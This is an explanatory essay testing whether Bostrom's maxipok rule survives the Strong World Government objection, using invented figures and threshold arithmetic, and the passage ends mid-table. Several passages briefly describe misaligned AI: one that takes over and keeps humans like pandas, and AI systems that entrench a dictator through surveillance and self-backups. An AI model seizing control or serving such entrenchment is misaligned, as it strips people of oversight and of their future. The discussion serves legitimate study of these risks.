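# Does counting permanent curtailment as existential catastrophe rescue the rule to avoid existential catastrophe first?

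## The rule, the objection to it and the reply by definition

Maxipok is a rule of thumb for people who want to do as much good as they can impartially, giving the same weight to someone born in a million years as to someone alive now. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed it in *Existential Risks* (2002). Under the rule, their first aim should be to make existential catastrophe, of which human extinction is the clearest example, as unlikely as possible. The idea caught on among longtermists, who think our biggest decisions matter most for their effect on the very long run.

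Critics object that anyone who followed the rule would permanently give up freedom, variety and much else that makes a future worth having, in exchange for slightly better odds of survival. Defenders reply that the critics have misread "existential catastrophe", which covers more than extinction, and that a civilisation stuck forever in a wretched condition has already suffered one. If they are right, the rule already gives the answer the critics want in their worst cases. But a definition broad enough to cover every bad future may leave the rule with nothing to add, because anyone applying it would have to weigh up all those futures anyway and could do that without the rule.

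### From expected value to maxipok

The expected value of an action is the average of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. A ticket that has a one in ten chance of paying £100, and otherwise pays nothing, has an expected value of £10. Someone who maximises expected value takes the action with the highest expected value, and so will accept a small chance of success if the prize is big enough.

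In "Astronomical Waste", a 2003 paper excerpted in the Alignment Forum's entry *Existential risk*, Bostrom compared changing when space is settled with changing whether it is settled at all. He reckoned that for a utilitarian, reducing existential risk by a single percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. If, for illustration, the good part of the future lasted a little over a billion years, with its value spread evenly, starting ten million years late would forfeit just under 1% of the total, while one more percentage point of probability would add 1% of the total. People alive today could not plausibly cause a delay anywhere near that long, so reducing the risk matters far more than avoiding delay. Bostrom concluded that standard utilitarians could simplify maximising expected aggregate utility to the maxim "Minimize existential risk!"

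The comparison is between probability and timing, and it leaves out how good the future civilisation would be if it came about. Most of the later problems with the rule start with that omission.

Bostrom had stated the rule a year earlier: "Maximize the probability of an okay outcome". He defined an okay outcome as "any outcome that avoids existential disaster". The rule's name, Maxipok, combines "maximise", "probability" and "OK". He argued that such a disaster would be enormously bad and that its chance was far from small. He thought it misguided to put the chance below 25%, and added that even 1% would justify serious attention.

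Bostrom also called maxipok "a kind of satisficing rule". To satisfice is to settle for what is good enough, and maxipok divides possible futures into good and bad and treats all the good ones alike. He distinguished it from maximin, the policy of choosing the action with the best worst case. Extinction is always possible, since a vacuum collapse that began in a remote galaxy could reach us at any moment, so the worst case is much the same whatever we do. Bostrom concluded that under maximin we should all start partying, because we would have to choose whatever brings the greatest benefits if the end is near.

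### What counts as an existential catastrophe

So the answer depends on how existential catastrophe is defined. In 2002 Bostrom defined an existential risk as one where an adverse outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In a 2013 paper, "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority", he specified that the extinction must be "premature" and the potential must be "for desirable future development". The philosopher Toby Ord shortened the definition in his book *The Precipice* (2020), where an existential catastrophe is "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". These are all versions of the broad definition, which counts both premature extinction and the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential as existential catastrophes. The narrow definition counts only premature extinction.

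Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, explains why the definition includes the word "premature". Humanity will eventually die out, if only through the heat death of the universe, and an extinction that nobody could have delayed is irrelevant to deciding what to do. She also points out that the loss of *Homo sapiens* need not be a disaster if our descendants evolve into another species that is as intelligent and as capable of a good life. But even a careful narrow definition leaves out cases that worry people who study these risks. Greaves lists a nuclear war whose survivors live at subsistence level and never rebuild, a totalitarian regime that takes permanent control of the world, and a change in climate that permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can feed.

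Bostrom's 2013 paper sorts existential catastrophes into four classes, defined in terms of "technological maturity", which is roughly the greatest control over nature that any civilisation could achieve. His 2002 paper also had four classes, but they had different names and match the later ones only approximately.

| Class (2013) | What happens | Nearest class in 2002 | An example from 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
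| Extinction | Humanity dies out before technological maturity | Bang | A genetically engineered virus |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity | Crunch | A world government, secure against revolt, that stops technological progress |
| Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches maturity in a badly and incurably flawed form | Shriek | A stable, intolerant world government that allows only a small part of the good things possible |
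| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, then ruins them for good | Whimper | Evolutionary competition that wears away whatever we value |

Two of the four examples from 2002 are repressive world governments, the kind of case critics now raise against the rule. Bostrom thought crunches much less likely than bangs, but he gave shrieks a "substantial probability" and wanted strategic planners to take them seriously. He also insisted that an existential disaster must be permanent. A Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade would be extremely horrible, he wrote, but not an existential disaster, because humanity could eventually recover from it.

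No objection to the rule can have prompted the broad wording, because the two first appeared in print together, in the same paper. This matters because a defender who widens a definition after hearing a counterexample is cheating, or at least changing the subject. The wording is slightly older than the published paper. Bostrom presented an early version of the paper in April 2001 at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organization. In his announcement of the draft, which survives as the Foresight Institute's *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, he described existential risks as ways in which humankind could go extinct "or have its potential permanently destroyed".

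Still, a reader might understandably come away with the narrow meaning. Vold and Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, found only one scholar who used the narrow definition, yet they cite two other works that call it the most common. Both could be correct if many people slip into the narrow definition when they talk but few write it down.

### The objection and the reply on one scale

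Comparing these positions requires a scale for how good a future is. On the scale used here, extinction now is 0 and the benchmark future is 1. The benchmark is the future we measure losses against, which could be the best one possible or the one we should now expect. Greaves also puts the zero point at extinction, since she takes the value of humanity's future to be the value that would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. A future worth 0.4 has 40% of the benchmark's added value over extinction. The threshold, which lies somewhere between 0 and 1, is the share of the benchmark's value below which an outcome counts as a catastrophe.

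Nobody has fixed the threshold, but the wording of the definitions suggests that it is low. Bostrom describes a shriek as realising only "an extremely narrow band" of what is possible and desirable. Ord says that he leaves the matter vague, but that very little of our potential remains after an existential catastrophe.

The general objection needs only an option that raises the probability that civilisation survives but permanently lowers the value of the civilisation that does. If extinction is worth 0, the expected value of an option is its probability of survival multiplied by the average value of the future given survival. The option therefore lowers expected value whenever it reduces that average value by a larger proportion than it raises the probability of survival. MacAskill and Assadi's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) centres on such a case, in which a world government ends the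 danger of extinction by bioterrorism but locks in more authoritarian control. Lock-in here means that civilisation enters a state it is extremely unlikely ever to leave.

This objection defeats the survival-only rule, which is to maximise the probability that Earth-originating civilisation survives, whatever its quality. Someone who follows that rule will accept even the largest loss of quality for even the smallest gain in the chance of survival.

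The reply by definition is that maxipok is a different rule. If the locked-in regime is bad enough, setting it up makes an okay outcome nearly impossible, so maxipok forbids it. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, the shorter statement of MacAskill and Assadi's case on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that most of the things that could be locked in, and that would take us away from the best outcomes, would leave the world less than 10% as good as it would otherwise have been. They "would therefore count as existential catastrophes in their own right".

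This example uses invented figures, with the threshold set at 0.1, to show which cases the reply handles. If nothing changes, civilisation has a 90% chance of surviving and a future worth 0.8 if it does, so the expected value is 0.72. A new regime would raise the chance of survival to 99% but lock in a future of some lower value. The table gives the better choice under each rule.

| Value locked in | Survival-only rule | Maxipok, broad definition | Expected value |
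|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | New regime (99% against 90%) | No change (0% against 90%) | No change (0.05 against 0.72) |
| 0.40 | New regime (99% against 90%) | New regime (99% against 90%) | No change (0.40 against 0.72) |
| 0.78 | New regime (99% against 90%) | New regime (99% against 90%) | New regime (0.77 against 0.72) |

The reply fully succeeds in the top row, where the survival-only rule goes badly wrong and maxipok with the broad definition does not. It doesn't help in the middle row. A future worth 0.40 has lost half the value it would have had, but it is still well above the threshold, so maxipok treats it as a success. MacAskill and Assadi's objection is about cases like this. They accept the broad definition, and say that a stable global totalitarian regime with no escape would be an existential catastrophe. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, they ask why anyone should care only about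 "drastic" losses when smaller ones could be just as permanent.

### Three ways for the rule to be vacuous

Raising the threshold can correct the middle row, but no fixed threshold suits both that case and one in which survival without the new regime is much less likely. With these figures, the threshold would have to be about 0.73, since a 99% chance of 0.73 is worth about as much as a 90% chance of 0.8. If the chance of survival without the regime were only 50%, the break-even value would drop to about 0.40. A regime that locked in 0.5 would then be well worth having, but the rule would forbid it with the threshold at 0.73. A defender could move the threshold to fit each situation, but that raises the question of what the rule is for.

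The complaint that the rule is vacuous can mean three different things, and a reply to one may not answer the others.

The reply can make the rule true by definition. If "existential catastrophe" ends up meaning any outcome so bad that avoiding it should come before everything else, then "avoid existential catastrophe first" is undeniable, but about as informative as "do the most important thing first". A sign of this is that the defender decides what counts as an existential catastrophe only after seeing the case. A defender who names a benchmark and a threshold beforehand avoids this problem, because the rule can then be wrong, as it is in the middle row of the table.

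A different complaint is that the rule ranks options exactly as expected value does, so it would never change what someone who already maximises expected value does. If every okay outcome scores 1 and every catastrophe scores 0, an action's average score is its probability of an okay outcome. A follower of maxipok is therefore already maximising an expected value, but on a very coarse scale. A standard result in decision theory is that two such scales rank all possible gambles alike only if one is a rescaled copy of the other. The two rankings would therefore match perfectly only if every future had one of just two values. MacAskill and Assadi call the approximate version of this condition Dichotomy, the claim that possible futures cluster near zero or near one very high value, with little in between.

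A defender may have no reason to mind this kind of agreement. When Bostrom wrote in 2003 that utilitarians could simplify their imperative to a maxim about risk, the maxim's whole appeal was that it agreed with the imperative. A maxim that always gives the right answer is useful, provided that it is easier to apply than the imperative it replaces.

The remaining complaint is that nobody can apply the rule until they have calculated expected value. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) proposed defining existential catastrophe in terms of expected value. Greaves suggests, without claiming a conclusive argument, that a definition by lost potential amounts to the same thing when "potential" is understood in the best way. If so, one must estimate the expected value of the future under a regime before one can tell whether that regime would be a catastrophe,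 and one could use such estimates to compare the options directly.

This overstates the difficulty in easy cases. Sorting outcomes takes less work than measuring their value. For example, one can be confident that a permanent slave state falls below 0.1 without knowing whether its value is 0.01 or 0.06. But close to the threshold, a small error in the estimate turns a failure into a success, so whoever applies the rule has to do all the arithmetic that it was meant to spare them.

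## A permanent dictatorship that prevents extinction

The reply by definition works best when the regime is terrible, permanent and good at keeping people alive. Cotton-Barratt and Ord's Example A is close to this. A totalitarian regime takes control of the Earth and uses mass surveillance to prevent rebellion, and nobody can escape. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano throws up so much ash that farming is impossible for decades and everyone dies.

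Under the narrow definition, the catastrophe is the eruption, and the thousands of years before it count as a success. Cotton-Barratt and Ord think the takeover had already done most of the damage, because from then on humanity was only waiting for something to wipe it out. Suppose everything that happens under the regime is worth 0.02 on the scale from extinction to the benchmark. If humanity had been on course for the benchmark, the takeover reduced the value of its future by 0.98 and the eruption by at most 0.02. Anyone who could prevent only one of the two should prevent the takeover, since preventing the eruption would only prolong the regime.

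Under the broad definition, the catastrophe happens at the takeover, because that is when humanity permanently lost its potential. Ord takes the same view in a passage of *The Precipice* quoted in *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. He counts a dystopia that lasts until outside forces destroy humanity as an existential catastrophe, even if it doesn't last for millions of years, provided that entering it closed off almost all of our potential. He calls the regime only "a dark age in our story" if our chances are still intact when it ends.

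Example A doesn't quite refute the survival-only rule, because the regime ends in extinction. A free civilisation might have settled other planets by then, or learned to survive an eruption, so someone who cared only about survival could also oppose the takeover. To separate the two rules, we need a regime under which humanity is more likely to survive than in the free world it replaces.

### How a dictatorship could become permanent

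All this would matter less if totalitarian regimes always collapsed on their own. The main totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century were short-lived. Hitler's Reich fell in its thirteenth year, the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China began moving towards a market economy after Mao died. In a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 book that Bostrom co-edited, the economist Bryan Caplan asked whether this was inherent in totalitarianism or just luck (he posted extracts from the chapter on Econlib in 2005). If it was luck, later dictators could learn from their predecessors' mistakes.

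Caplan's answer depends on succession. A regime that wants to last needs new leaders as committed as the old ones, and they may lose their faith if they see how people live elsewhere. But a totalitarian state with freer rivals can't shut out the rest of the world without falling dangerously behind, so it has to expose its future leaders to influences that might lead them to liberalise. A totalitarian world government would have no rivals and so wouldn't face this problem. He concluded that the great political danger is movement towards world government, and the great technological danger is anything that makes succession easier.

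Stephen Clare, in a newer profile for 80,000 Hours, also called *Risks of stable totalitarianism* (2024), describes how advanced AI could help a regime both defeat its rivals and stay in power. A state with much better AI than its rivals could conquer or coerce them. Automated surveillance could find resistance movements before they grew, and a dictator could leave an AI system in charge to pursue his goals after his death. MacAskill and Assadi point out that such a system could keep backups of itself and reload the originals to check that its goals hadn't drifted. They also suggest that even a fairly short dictatorship might become permanent. A ruler who was secure for ten years could use that time to find a way to keep power for another twenty, and if human-level AI arrived in those twenty years, he could entrench himself indefinitely.

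That is how it could happen, but estimates of how likely it is are guesses. Caplan gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand. Clare estimated 0.3% for roughly the next century by multiplying a 25% chance that technology will make entrenchment possible, a 25% chance that someone will try it and a 5% chance that they will succeed. He said he was quite unsure of all three. Neither figure is the probability of lock-in if people deliberately set up a worldwide surveillance state, which anyone deciding whether to set one up would need to know.

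### A safe dictatorship against a dangerous freedom

People might have a serious reason to set up such a dictatorship. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagined a history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Some future invention, perhaps in biology, could be about as easy to misuse. Bostrom argued that a civilisation able to cope with any such invention would need to watch everyone in the world in real time, and that in some scenarios it would have to start before the invention appeared. He said this didn't settle whether such surveillance would be desirable. Caplan had warned in a 2008 Econlib post that exaggerated fears of doomsday could be used to justify a world government, which could turn out to be the greater threat.

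As an invented example, suppose a free world has a 10% chance of extinction and otherwise achieves the benchmark. A surveillance state would cut that chance to 1% but lock in a future worth 0.02.

| Rule | Free world | Surveillance state | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival-only rule | 90% | 99% | Surveillance state |
| Maxipok, broad definition | 90% | 0% | Free world |
| Expected value | 0.90 | About 0.02 | Free world |

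Maxipok is right about this case. A defender doesn't need a generous threshold for drastic loss to say so, since keeping only a fiftieth of the benchmark is plainly a drastic loss.

However, the rule can give a different answer from expected value. If the free world's chance of extinction were 99%, its expected value would be 0.01, and the surveillance state would be about twice as good. Under maxipok, the free world would still be the better choice, because it has a 1% chance of an okay outcome and the surveillance state has none. By expected value that is a mistake, although a small one on a scale from 0 to 1. It happens because the rule counts a future worth 0.02 as no better than extinction.

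The 10% also has to be a risk of existential catastrophe, which is a stricter standard than Bostrom used in his paper on surveillance, where he counted any disaster at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. Preventing such a disaster could be an excellent reason for some surveillance, but if civilisation would recover from it, preventing it doesn't raise the probability we should maximise under maxipok. The rule therefore gives less support to a surveillance state than Bostrom's argument might suggest.

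### When lock-in is only a risk

So far the regime has been certain to last forever, and no real decision would come with that guarantee. Suppose instead that the surveillance state either becomes permanent or gives way, once the danger has passed, to a civilisation as good as the free world would have been. Let *q* be the chance that it becomes permanent if civilisation survives. The state now leads to an okay outcome only if civilisation survives and lock-in doesn't happen, and the probability of that is 0.99 × (1 − *q*). Maxipok accepts the state if this is higher than the free world's 0.90:

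0.99 × (1 − *q*) > 0.90, so *q* < 1 − 0.90/0.99, or about 9.1%.

So the rule doesn't always forbid dictatorship. Under it, someone who thought the chance of lock-in was 5% should set up the state, and someone who thought it was 15% should refuse. The highest acceptable chance depends on the two extinction risks, as these further invented figures show.

| Extinction risk in the free world | Extinction risk under the state | Highest acceptable chance of lock-in |
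|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 1% |
| 10% | 5% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 1% | 9.1% |
| 50% | 1% | 49.5% |

Even a state that removed all risk of extinction would be acceptable only if its chance of lock-in were lower than the free world's chance of extinction. A less effective state would have to meet a stricter limit, and there is some reason to doubt how effective it would be. According to Bayesian Investor's review of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the book's chapter on totalitarianism claims that such regimes are worse at foreseeing disasters but in some ways better equipped to handle the ones they take seriously. A government built to stop bioterrorism might therefore succeed at that but fail to foresee a different disaster.

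Calculating expected value gives almost the same limit. If a locked-in future is worth 0.02, the break-even chance of lock-in is about 9.3% instead of 9.1%, and at 0.1 it is still only about 10.1%. Someone who had already calculated expected value would rarely change their mind because of maxipok. But everyone else can use maxipok without deciding exactly how bad the dictatorship would be, which is the hardest part of the calculation. They need three probabilities and the judgement that the regime would fall below the threshold. So the complaint that nobody can apply the rule without first calculating expected value is wrong here.

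The probabilities are harder to establish. Caplan's chapter, which Clare quotes, puts the chance of long-lasting world totalitarianism at 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't fall over the next thousand years, and at 25% if it falls to one. If every such regime became permanent, the 25% chance would be well above the 9.1% threshold in the worked example, and maxipok would reject a world government. But a regime that lasts a thousand years may not be permanent. If fewer than about 36% of such regimes became permanent, the chance of lock-in would fall below 9.1% and maxipok would favour a world government.

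Caplan's 25% may also be the wrong starting point. It covers every way the world could end up with one country, including conquest by a dictator, so it may be too high for a voluntary union of democracies. It is probably too low for a government that spies on everyone from its first day. In its older profile, 80,000 Hours says it is unsure whether the extra safety from surveillance is worth the risk to political freedom. Maxipok specifies which probabilities to compare, but not their values.

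The calculation also assumes that the danger is gone by the time the dictatorship falls. If the 10% risk of extinction comes back, the chance of an okay outcome under the state is 0.99 × (1 − *q*) × 0.90, which is below 0.90 even when lock-in is impossible. The dictatorship would then have only delayed the danger and added a little risk of its own. Bostrom notes that a dangerous technology may stop being a threat once people develop a defence, but that for some technologies no defence may be possible. In that case the surveillance would have to be permanent. The safety argument would then work under maxipok only if people could design permanent surveillance that still left room for a good future, which is much harder to promise than a temporary emergency government.

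### Has the defender changed the subject?

In the original example, where lock-in is certain, maxipok requires people to accept ten times the risk of extinction they would face under the surveillance state. That will surprise anyone who took "avoid existential catastrophe first" to mean "survive first". They might reasonably suspect that the defender has changed the rule while keeping its wording.

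*Sequence summary*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar complaint about the term "existential catastrophe". A civilisation could spread to the stars and last until the end of the universe, yet count as having suffered an existential catastrophe because people's lives contained much less welfare than we had hoped. The post calls this odd and unhelpful. It does sound odd, since "existential" suggests that existence is at stake. Cotton-Barratt and Ord partly agree, and recommend saying "extinction risk" whenever that term will do.

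It is much weaker as a complaint about the argument. The broad wording is as old as the rule, so defenders didn't invent it to escape this case. Example A also provides a reason for the wording that is unrelated to saving maxipok. Longtermists think extinction is so much worse than other disasters mainly because it would destroy the whole future, and a permanent dictatorship would destroy nearly all of it. It would be strange to care about that loss only when nobody is left alive. Anyone who insists that survival must come first needs to explain why it matters so much when almost everything that made it worth having is gone.

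The complaint does show that defenders of the rule have to use the same definition throughout. Almost everyone wants to prevent human extinction, so defenders may be tempted to appeal to that goal when asking for support and to use the broad definition only when a critic mentions dictators. A government that agrees to prevent existential catastrophe should know that it might have to reject a measure that would make extinction less likely.

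### What putting survival first would mean in practice

One view that would support the survival-only rule is that nothing short of extinction has permanent effects, so even a global dictatorship eventually fades and leaves no trace. MacAskill and Assadi call this persistence scepticism. If it were true, Example A could happen only if the volcano erupted before the regime ended, and a dictatorship that got civilisation through a dangerous century would be worth accepting. They reject it because they think lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. If Clare's 0.3% is right, dictatorships alone could make lock-in that likely only if the risk of extinction were 0.3% or less, but lock-in also includes outcomes such as a permanent division of space among rival groups.

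The two rules also lead to different work. MacAskill and Assadi's example is AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Ord ranks it as the highest priority in *The Precipice*. The survival-only rule is about the survival of Earth-originating civilisation, which doesn't have to contain any humans. If AI systems killed everyone and carried on building, trading and exploring, a civilisation that began on Earth would still exist. MacAskill and Assadi conclude that the rule would not lead anyone to work on alignment. This is slightly too strong, because a follower of the rule would still have a reason to work on it if misaligned systems were likely to destroy themselves as well, even though the deaths of all humans would not in themselves count as a failure.

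Rewriting the rule to protect the human species would fix that problem but leave another. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a misaligned AI that takes over and creates a future of almost no value, but keeps some humans alive the way we conserve giant pandas. Under a rule about the survival of *Homo sapiens*, this would be a success. Under the broad definition, it is an existential catastrophe for the same reason as the takeover in Example A. People are still alive, but they have permanently lost control of a future that could have been very good.

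## A world government that costs five per cent of future value

The dictatorships considered so far destroy nearly everything that makes a future worth having, so the reply by definition can deal with them. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a much milder regime in its main counterexample, Strong World Government. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a future in which advanced bioweapons give small terrorist groups the means to kill everyone on Earth, and the world's governments have to decide whether to form a strong world government. Forming one would reduce the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to 0%. But it would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control over citizens, which would lower the value of future civilisation by 5% at all future times.

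The benchmark, with a value of 1, is the future civilisation would have if it survived without the government. Refusing the government gives a 99% chance of that future, so its expected value is 0.99. Forming the government guarantees a future worth 0.95. The world gains 0.01 from the lower risk of extinction but loses 0.05 in quality, so expected value falls by 0.04. Bostrom estimated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point was worth a delay of more than ten million years. By that measure, the loss of quality is as bad as a delay of more than fifty million years.

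Under maxipok, only the chance of an okay outcome counts. That chance is 100% with the government and 99% without it, so the world should form the government. *Against Maxipok* describes this as "saving the world in a way that makes it worse".

The case leaves out every danger except bioterrorism, but this doesn't change which option is better if the government has no effect on the other dangers. Suppose these dangers carry a 20% risk of extinction either way. Both expected values shrink by a fifth, to about 0.79 without the government and 0.76 with it. The government would be worth the loss of 5% of future value if it also prevented enough nuclear wars or other disasters to cut that 20% to below about 16.6%. So the example is an argument against a rule that would have us accept a world government on these terms, not against world government in general.

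### Why the definition does not help

The loss in this case is permanent, but the broad definition also requires it to be drastic. Ord suggests a simple test, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022): an existential catastrophe has happened if the best future still open to us is worth "just a small fraction" of the best one we could have reached before. The world government leaves 95% of that value. *Against Maxipok* explains a drastic loss as one that makes the future roughly as bad as extinction would, and a 5% loss is only a twentieth as bad. Extinction is therefore the only outcome of either option that counts as an existential catastrophe, and the broad definition gives the same verdict as the narrow one.

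If the future could contain trillions of people, 5% of its value is far more than everything at stake in the lives of people alive today, so a defender might answer that losing it is drastic in absolute terms. But a permanent loss of 0.1% could also be enormous by that measure. If absolute size were enough, almost any lasting change for the worse would be an existential catastrophe, and under maxipok we should treat it as no better than extinction.

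It makes more sense to question the story, because nobody deciding whether to form a world government would know that it would reduce future value by exactly 5%. Suppose instead that there is a 5% chance that the government turns totalitarian and locks in a worthless future, and a 95% chance that it does no harm. Its expected value is still 0.95, but its chance of an okay outcome is now 95%, which is lower than 99%, so maxipok gives the right answer. The same holds for any chance of such a dystopia above 1%, which is far below Caplan's 25% for long-lasting totalitarianism in a world with only one country.

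So the rule can handle a small chance of disaster but not a modest loss that is certain, even when the expected harm is the same. MacAskill and Assadi stipulate that the loss is certain, which is legitimate in a counterexample but leaves open how often anyone will face such a choice. They claim only that we "may" face decisions like this one. It isn't hard to imagine a government that permanently makes the world duller and less free without making it a nightmare.

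### Raising the threshold

A stricter threshold gives the right answer in this case. If an outcome must be worth at least 0.96 to count as okay, accepting the world government is certain to produce an existential catastrophe, while refusing it gives a 99% chance of avoiding one. It is odd to class a future with 95% of the benchmark's value with extinction, but a defender might accept that odd use of language because it gives the right answer.

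The stricter threshold gives the wrong answer when the risk is larger. Suppose bioterrorism carries a 50% risk of extinction, and the government would remove all of that risk but again reduce future value by 5%. The expected value is now 0.95 with the government and 0.50 without it, so the world should clearly form it. With the threshold at 0.96, maxipok still forbids this, because refusing gives a 50% chance of an okay outcome and forming the government gives none. The stricter threshold gains 0.04 in expected value in the original case but loses 0.45 in this one.

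To see that no other threshold would do better, let *p* be the risk of extinction without the government, *q* the proportion of future value lost under the government, and *t* the threshold. (The last section used *q* for the chance of lock-in, which is certain here.) The government removes the whole risk, so the expected value is 1 − *q* with it and 1 − *p* without it.

Expected value favours the government if 1 − *q* > 1 − *p*, so *q* < *p*.

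Maxipok favours the government if 1 − *q* ≥ *t*, so *q* ≤ 1 − *t*.

The second condition holds because the government leads to one outcome for certain. If that outcome reaches the threshold, the chance of an okay outcome is 100%, which is higher than 1 − *p* for any risk above zero. If it falls short, the chance is 0%, and refusing is better for any risk below 100%. The size of the risk therefore doesn't affect the choice, so a follower of maxipok will give up as much future value to remove a 1% risk as to remove a 50% risk, which can't be right.

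Under expected value, the largest share of future value that anyone should give up is *p*. Ayres and Sandilya (1986) derived a similar limit for catastrophes in general in *Catastrophe avoidance and risk aversion*. They showed that maximising expected utility caps the percentage of utility that one may give up to prevent a catastrophe, and that the cap falls in proportion to the catastrophe's probability. They pointed out that this makes protection against unlikely catastrophes look less worthwhile. Anyone who thinks this undervalues such protection is objecting to expected value itself, and a better definition of catastrophe won't answer that objection.

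A fixed threshold leads to a mistaken acceptance when *p* < *q* ≤ 1 − *t*, and to a mistaken refusal when 1 − *t* < *q* < *p*. For any threshold strictly between 0 and 1, some values of *p* and *q* meet each condition. The table gives invented examples. The first entry in each bracket is the expected value of accepting the government.

| Threshold | A government that maxipok wrongly favours | A government that maxipok wrongly forbids |
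|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Costs 50% to remove a 1% risk (0.50 against 0.99) | Costs 92% to remove a 99% risk (0.08 against 0.01) |
| 0.50 | Costs 40% to remove a 1% risk (0.60 against 0.99) | Costs 60% to remove a 90% risk (0.40 against 0.10) |
| 0.96 | Costs 4% to remove a 1% risk (0.96 against 0.99) | Costs 5% to remove a 50% risk (0.95 against 0.50) |

Moving the threshold makes one kind of error less serious and the other more serious. Accepting the government by mistake can lose almost 1 − *t* of future value, if it reduces that value by as much as the threshold allows and removes only a negligible risk. Refusing it by mistake can lose almost *t*, if the reduction would be just over the limit and extinction is nearly certain without the government. These two worst-case losses add up to 1 wherever the threshold is set.

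Someone could still prefer mistaken acceptances to mistaken refusals. If no decision removed more than a 4% risk, a threshold of 0.96 would never lead to a mistaken refusal, and each mistaken acceptance would lose less than 0.04 of future value. But Bostrom thought it misguided to put the total risk of existential disaster below 25%. If he was right, some decisions might remove much more than a 4% risk, and a high threshold does the most damage in those decisions.

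### How much a rule of thumb can get wrong

Bostrom offered maxipok as a rule of thumb, so a defender can admit all these errors and keep the rule. In *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, Cotton-Barratt objects to calling maxipok false. He argues that no heuristic is right every time, and that a heuristic should be judged by how often it gives good answers compared with others people might use. He says that before giving up maxipok he would have wanted practical guidelines for finding better actions, as well as proof that better actions exist.

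This is a fair standard, and it means that it matters how often cases like Strong World Government arise. If the threshold is 0.1 and the government removes a 1% risk, maxipok gives the wrong answer whenever the permanent loss is more than 1% but no more than 90%. The rule will have a good record only if few real choices fall in that range.

Cotton-Barratt is also the commenter who suggested that most harmful lock-ins would leave the world less than 10% as good, which would put most of them outside the range. He says he finds this view intuitively appealing, and he stresses the word "most". Maxipok is a good heuristic here only if this guess about governments and technologies that don't exist yet is right.

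The condition *q* < *p* also gives us a competing heuristic for this kind of choice: we should not permanently give up a larger share of the future's value than the risk of extinction we remove. To reject the world government, we don't need to know that it would reduce the future's value by 5%, only to be confident that the loss would be more than 1%. If the risk were 50%, we would only have to be confident that the loss would be less than half to accept it. This rule is hardly more difficult to apply than maxipok, and it takes account of the size of the risk.

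A defender could accommodate this heuristic by setting a new threshold for each choice. If *t* is 1 − *p*, then *q* ≤ 1 − *t* becomes *q* ≤ *p*, and the two verdicts agree except when the options are equally good. The threshold would be 0.99 when bioterrorism carries a 1% risk and 0.50 when it carries a 50% risk. But the same world government would then be an existential catastrophe in the first case and a success in the second. Because 1 − *p* is the expected value of refusing the world government, calling it a catastrophe would only mean that it was worth less than the alternative, and anyone who knew that would already know which option to choose.

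### Expected value as an average over thresholds

If every possible future is worth between 0 and 1, an option's expected value equals the probability that its outcome is worth more than a threshold, averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1. A rule that uses a single threshold goes wrong because it ignores the probabilities at all the others.

Exam results work the same way. Suppose pupils take an exam marked in whole numbers out of 100, and a teacher works out the proportion who would pass if the pass mark were 1, then 2, and so on up to 100. The average of these hundred pass rates is the average mark, written as a percentage, because a pupil with 70 marks passes at 70 of the 100 pass marks. A school that looks only at how many pupils get 40 or more has only one of the hundred pass rates it would need to work out the average mark.

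Futures work in the same way, except that the threshold can take any value between 0 and 1. A future worth 0.7 exceeds every threshold below 0.7 and no others, so it exceeds 70% of them. If *V* is the uncertain value of the future, E(*V*) is its expected value and P(*V* > *t*) is the probability that it exceeds *t*, then

E(*V*) = ∫₀¹ P(*V* > *t*) d*t*.

The integral is an average because the thresholds cover an interval of length 1. To prove the formula for a finite list of outcomes, take an outcome with probability *a* and value *v*. It adds *a* to P(*V* > *t*) at every threshold below *v* and nothing at the others, so it adds *a* × *v* to the integral. The sum of these products over all outcomes is the expected value.

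In Strong World Government the calculation looks like this.

| Range of thresholds | Chance of exceeding them with the government | Chance without it | Contribution to the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.95 | 100% | 99% | 0.95 × 0.01 = +0.0095 |
| 0.95 to 1 | 0% | 99% | 0.05 × −0.99 = −0.0495 |
| Average over all thresholds | 0.95 | 0.99 | −0.04 |

The government is ahead at 95% of thresholds, but only by one percentage point, and behind by 99 points at the other 5%. A defender who fixes the threshold at 0.1, or anywhere else below 0.95, counts only the one-point advantage. If the risk of extinction is 50%, the government is ahead by 50 points at 95% of thresholds, which adds 0.475 to the average, and behind by 50 points at the rest, which subtracts 0.025. The net result is 0.45 in the government's favour, as before.

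It also follows that when one of two options has the higher expected value, it must be ahead at some threshold, since otherwise its average couldn't be higher. A defender who sees both options first can therefore always choose a threshold that gives the right verdict. Critics usually present their cases as a choice between two options, so the reply by definition looks more successful than it is.

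With three options, there may be no such threshold. Suppose, again with invented figures, that doing nothing about bioterrorism carries a 50% chance of extinction and otherwise achieves the benchmark. A world government guarantees survival but halves the value of the future. An inspection treaty carries a 5% chance of extinction, a 50% chance of a future worth 0.5 and a 45% chance of the benchmark.

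| Option | Chance of an okay outcome, threshold up to 0.5 | Chance of an okay outcome, threshold above 0.5 | Expected value |
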